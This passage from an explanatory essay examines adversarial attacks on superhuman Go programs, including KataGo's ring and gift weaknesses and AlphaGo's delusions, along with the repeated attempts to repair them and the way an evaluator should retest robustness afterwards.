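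An evaluator can also test the method on a program with a known weakness, such as the 2022 version of KataGo. If the method can't find the ring weakness in KataGo with the same budget, its failure to beat a new program is almost no evidence that the new program is safe.

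## Repairing a weakness and testing again

After an evaluator reports a weakness, developers usually train the program further and run the same test again. Passing that test doesn't show how much the training fixed. The training may have fixed only the position in the test, so that moving a few stones brings the error back. It may have fixed a whole class of positions, such as all large rings, but not the cause of the error. Or it may have removed the cause, in which case the program should also improve in positions that nobody had connected with the failure.

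### AlphaGo's delusions

In June 2016, three months after AlphaGo's loss to Lee Sedol, Aja Huang said in his Leiden talk that the problem was fixed. According to wineandgolover, the newer version found the right reply to Lee's move 78 in the same position. A forum member who watched the recording had the impression that the team had mostly trained the program for longer. Huang suggested two possible causes of the problem, the depth of the refutation and the value network's lack of similar positions. Longer training could have helped with either, so the correct reply doesn't show which was right.

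David Silver gave a broader account in an online question session in October 2017. He wrote that before the Lee Sedol match, the team had noticed that AlphaGo occasionally had "delusions", in which it would "systematically misunderstand the board in a manner that could persist for ...". He said the team was tempted to fix this by adding human knowledge of Go, but eventually erased the delusions by using less human knowledge and relying more on reinforcement learning. He also said they had never guided AlphaGo to address specific weaknesses. If so, the newer version had probably not just memorised the answer to move 78, and the repair may also have covered similar positions.

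Hsu (2020), summarising an interview with Silver, reports that these delusions had shown up in about one game in five. If they had still made AlphaGo Master lose a fifth of its games, its chance of winning all 60 online games would have been about one in 650,000. So the delusions must have become much rarer, or at least caused far fewer losses, in ordinary games against professionals.

Outsiders could check little beyond that. DeepMind retired AlphaGo without releasing it, and Silver said its code was too intricate to open-source. Nobody outside the company could give the new version the position after move 78, try the wedge with different stones around it, or train an opponent against it. Silver also said there would always be weaknesses, because optimal play is infeasible.

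At least one delusion may well have survived. KataGo's error with circular groups fits Silver's description, and other programs trained much like AlphaGo Zero make the same error. AlphaGo Zero probably made it too, but nobody outside DeepMind can test that program.

### Teaching KataGo about rings

KataGo is open source, so other people could test its repairs. In December 2022, after Wang and colleagues had published their attack, David Wu began starting 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games from hand-written ring positions. KataGo played both sides from there, so its training data now included games in which rings came under attack. Wu added more positions as online players found other kinds of ring, and the share grew to a few tenths of a percent.

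The original adversary, which had won 97% of its games against the 2022 network, stopped winning. But after Wang and colleagues trained it further, it won 47% of its games against the May 2023 network when KataGo used 4,096 visits.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) continued this work with several of the same researchers. The team first attacked KataGo's strongest network from December 2023, which had trained on rings for a year. After more training, the ring adversary won 65% of games at 4,096 visits and 27% at 65,536. It now built almost the same shape inside the ring every time. Tseng and colleagues suspect that fewer kinds of ring worked after Wu's training.

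The researchers trained another adversary from an early copy of the original adversary, saved before it had learned to use rings. The new adversary exploited a different weakness, using what they call the *gift attack*, and won 91% of its games against KataGo at 512 visits. They estimate that this KataGo network is already superhuman at 64 visits. Training the new adversary took 6% as much computation as training the network.

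The gift attack relies on superko, the rule against repeating an earlier whole-board position. KataGo makes the gift by adding a stone next to one of its own, and the adversary captures both. KataGo then needs to capture one stone back, but superko forbids this because it would restore the board to its position before the gift. As a result, one of the adversary's dead groups comes back to life. A person would not offer the gift, which would not have helped KataGo even without superko. KataGo offers it even though it trained with superko rules and its network receives a list of the moves they forbid.

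Wu found that older networks also misjudged the positions that the gift adversary exploited, so the weakness was not new. The adversary seemed to work only against recent networks, probably because it had learned to steer the December 2023 network into those positions and could not do the same with the others.

In February 2024, Wu added positions from both attacks to KataGo's training. By May, the ring adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits had fallen from 65% to 3%. The gift adversary's win rate had fallen from 91% to zero in 200 games at 512 visits, which puts its true win rate below about 1.5% with 95% confidence. Judged by games against these old adversaries, Wu had repaired both weaknesses.

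Tseng and colleagues then took the adversary that had attacked the May 2023 network and trained it against the May 2024 one. It learned to build a larger, oblong ring and won 75% of its games at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536. This extra training took 293 processor days, about 0.7% of the computation used to train the network, or 9% if all the adversary's earlier training is included. The win rate was still rising when they stopped.

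### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Wu's method depends on people supplying positions. Tseng and colleagues also tried a repair that needs no knowledge of Go. They started with the 2022 KataGo network and the original ring adversary, and ran nine rounds of training. In each round, they first trained KataGo until its results stopped improving, with 18% of its games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself. They then trained the adversary against the new KataGo.

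With 256 visits, KataGo soon won over 95% of its games against each new adversary, and it could usually beat all the earlier ones too. But it rarely won every game, even though these adversaries played badly by ordinary standards. The nine defences took 282 processor days in total, and the nine attacks took 5,114, about 18 times as many.

The ninth adversary still won 42% of its games against the final KataGo at 65,536 visits, although it had never trained against more than 512 visits. The researchers trained two more adversaries against the final network without using any of the intermediate ones. One started from the early copy that hadn't yet learned to use rings, and the other from the original ring adversary.

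| Adversary | Wins at 512 visits | Wins at 4,096 visits | Adversary's share of KataGo's training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ninth-round adversary | – | 59% | 26% |
| From the early copy | 81% | 4% | 5% |
| From the original ring adversary | 91% | 5% | 9% |

The adversary from the early copy had found its own ring attack. It gets KataGo to build parts of the ring from *bamboo joints*, each made of two pairs of stones with a gap between them. A joint is normally safe because if the opponent plays in the gap, the owner can connect through the remaining space. But the adversary removes the ring's other liberties and then threatens to split a joint. KataGo connects the joint, which fills the ring's last liberty, and loses the ring on the next move. KataGo could have saved the ring by capturing one of several adversary stones that had only one liberty left.

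All these attacks used rings, so after nine rounds KataGo was still vulnerable even in the class of positions it was training on. The adversaries differed mainly in the ring's size and position and in the group inside it. People who can defend against one variant can defend against the others, but KataGo had to learn each new one separately. In the comments on *Beyond the Board*, a post about the study, KataGo's developer also classed the bamboo-joint attack as a ring attack and doubted that the particular variant an adversary finds means much.

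An evaluator who stopped at one of the middle rounds might have wrongly concluded that the repair had worked. The fifth, sixth and eighth adversaries did badly once KataGo used 16 or more visits, but the ninth later beat every version of KataGo from the earlier rounds, including the three that those adversaries had played against. The earlier adversaries had probably just got stuck, and some had received little training.

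The repair also made KataGo weaker in ordinary games. The unrepaired network won 66% of its games against the final one when both used 4,096 visits. Tseng and colleagues estimate the drop in strength at 107 Elo points, which still leaves the repaired network far above any human player.

### A transformer instead of convolutions

To test Wu's suggestion that convolutional layers cause the error, Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program with a vision transformer instead. The program learned from self-play, without any of KataGo's games. They estimated that after 563 processor days of training, it was just short of superhuman at 32,768 visits and superhuman at 65,536. It also won two of three games against professionals.

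The original ring adversary won 2.5% of its games against the transformer at 512 visits without further training. After 409 more processor days of training, it won 78% at 65,536 visits. That used about 73% as much compute as the transformer's training, and the transformer had been trained far less than KataGo.

The new adversary was also very effective against a small convolutional network that the researchers had trained in nearly the same way for comparison, so the weakness it exploited was not specific to transformers.

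The weakness can therefore occur without convolutions, although the two kinds of network could reach the same wrong judgement by different calculations. Tseng and colleagues think self-play is a more likely common cause. They accept that a much deeper transformer might do better, but theirs misjudged a ring even on an 11-by-11 board, where the network has much less distance to cover. They also cite another group's hybrid of the two designs, which handled ring positions better than a similar convolutional network but was still vulnerable.

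### KataGo since 2024

The KataGo project released its first version with official support for transformers on 29 July 2026. It described the new networks as stronger and more efficient than all earlier ones, and planned to use them for self-play once enough volunteers had upgraded. Their greater strength doesn't show whether they handle rings better, and neither do the old attack results, which come from different networks. No published study seems to have trained an adversary against a KataGo network released after May 2024.

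KataGo's release notes from August 2024 to May 2026, ending with *Bunch of bugfixes yay, and better Metal for MacOS* (2026), list no changes aimed at ring attacks. This is weak evidence about the current defences, because Wu made the repairs through the training positions, not the program's code.

The notes describe an optional feature, added in October 2025, that corrects KataGo's evaluation of individual positions during analysis. If the user plays through a variation and KataGo discovers a good move it had missed, it stores the new evaluation. When the user goes back to an earlier position, the search is much more likely to find the move. This is useful to someone studying a game, but it doesn't change the network, so KataGo can make the same mistake in a similar position. An evaluator should turn the feature off, or clear its memory between tests, to avoid mistaking a stored evaluation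 for a general repair.

### How to run the retest

Before the repair begins, the evaluator should set aside whole families of positions for testing. For rings, the program could train only on those with a small group inside and be tested on those with a large group or an unresolved capturing fight. A random split will put near-copies of the test positions in the training set, and the program may then seem to have learned more than it has, as with Zahavy and colleagues' fortresses.

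The test should also include rings that are safe and rings that a stone has broken. Otherwise, a program could pass by defending every ring, even when it doesn't need to. It would then waste moves in ordinary games, and an opponent could exploit that too.

After these tests, the evaluator should train new adversaries from several starting points. Continuing to train the old adversary is a good way to find variants of the known weakness, such as the oblong ring. Training from scratch, or from an early copy, is more likely to find something new, such as the gift attack. When Tseng and colleagues started instead from KataGo's 2022 network, the adversary made no visible progress against that network in 50 million training steps.

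The evaluator should test each attack with the program set to many levels of search. The bamboo-joint adversary seems strong when the program uses 512 visits, but it wins only 4% of its games at 4,096. Tseng and colleagues also measured how much extra search the program needed to beat a copy of itself with a fixed number of visits. The defended programs needed more search than that to beat the strongest adversaries, so extra search was correcting the error slowly. The evaluator should also vary the adversary's search. With no search, the gift adversary and the two extra adversaries from the nine-round experiment still won 13% to 29% of their games against programs with 512 visits, so they weren't winning just by looking further ahead.

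An evaluator can test whether an adversary has exposed a weakness or is simply the better player by letting a person take over from the program at the critical move. Tseng and colleagues call a program *human-robust* if no person taking over in this way, without hindsight, would consistently and deliberately get a much better result. None of their defended programs met this standard, because an amateur could make the saving move almost every time.

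The repaired program should also play the old version in ordinary games, with both versions given the same amount of search and each playing both colours. A large loss of strength may be unacceptable to someone who uses the program to analyse normal games, though a tournament player facing hostile opponents might accept it.

Finally, the evaluator should report how much computation a successful attack takes. Tseng and colleagues measure this as the least computation needed to train an adversary that reaches a chosen win rate while using no more computation per move than the program. The true minimum is unknown, so any successful attack gives only an upper limit. For a 50% win rate, the limit is at most the computation used to train the program itself, because an exact copy would win half the games.

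The report should state what it counts as compute for the attack and for training the program. The attack on the May 2024 network took 0.7% of the compute used to train that network if the attacker already had the older adversary, and 9% if the attacker started from nothing. The ninth-round adversary took 26% of the compute used to train the repaired KataGo, when that total includes training the earlier adversaries. Without them, the figure would be about 33%.

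### Finite faults or a lasting gap

Silver thinks that enough learning removes such errors. In a podcast interview quoted in *Creator David Silver On AlphaZero's (Infinite?) Strength*, he argued that a complex system has to be able to correct its own errors, and that more rounds of reinforcement learning were the right way to fix delusions. On this view, a strong program has a finite number of serious faults, and developers can work through them.

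Parts of Tseng and colleagues' results support him. Defending against a known attack took little computation, and KataGo usually retained its earlier defences. The attacks may also have become harder to find. The first-round adversary needed 238 processor days to reach opponents with 1,024 visits, while the ninth needed 1,005 to reach opponents with 512. But the researchers changed the settings and their rules for stopping between rounds, so these figures don't reliably measure progress. The nine defences also added only about 1.3% to the computation used for the original KataGo network, so a much larger effort might work.

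The opposite reading is that greater strength doesn't make a program robust, and that repairs of this kind mostly replace one variant of the weakness with another. Every defended program lost to a new attack, and most of those attacks still used rings. As the transformer trained, it became stronger in ordinary play but more vulnerable to the original ring adversary. The evidence from the methods tested so far supports this reading better, although it doesn't show that every Go program must have such a weakness.

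A fairer test would fix the target for every round, such as a 75% win rate against the program at 4,096 visits, and measure the least compute an attack needs to reach it. If that amount kept rising, and the program also improved against families of rings it had never trained on, Silver's view would look more likely. If each new attack needed about as much compute as the last, or stronger networks were no harder to exploit, the results would favour the opposite view.

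Changing how the program learns would help identify the cause. It could train against varied opponents, including some rewarded for finding its weaknesses, without anyone giving it ring positions. If it learned to judge rings correctly and new adversaries failed to beat it, ordinary self-play would be a likely cause. If it still misjudged rings, the evaluator would have to check whether they had ever come up in training before concluding that the network was at fault.
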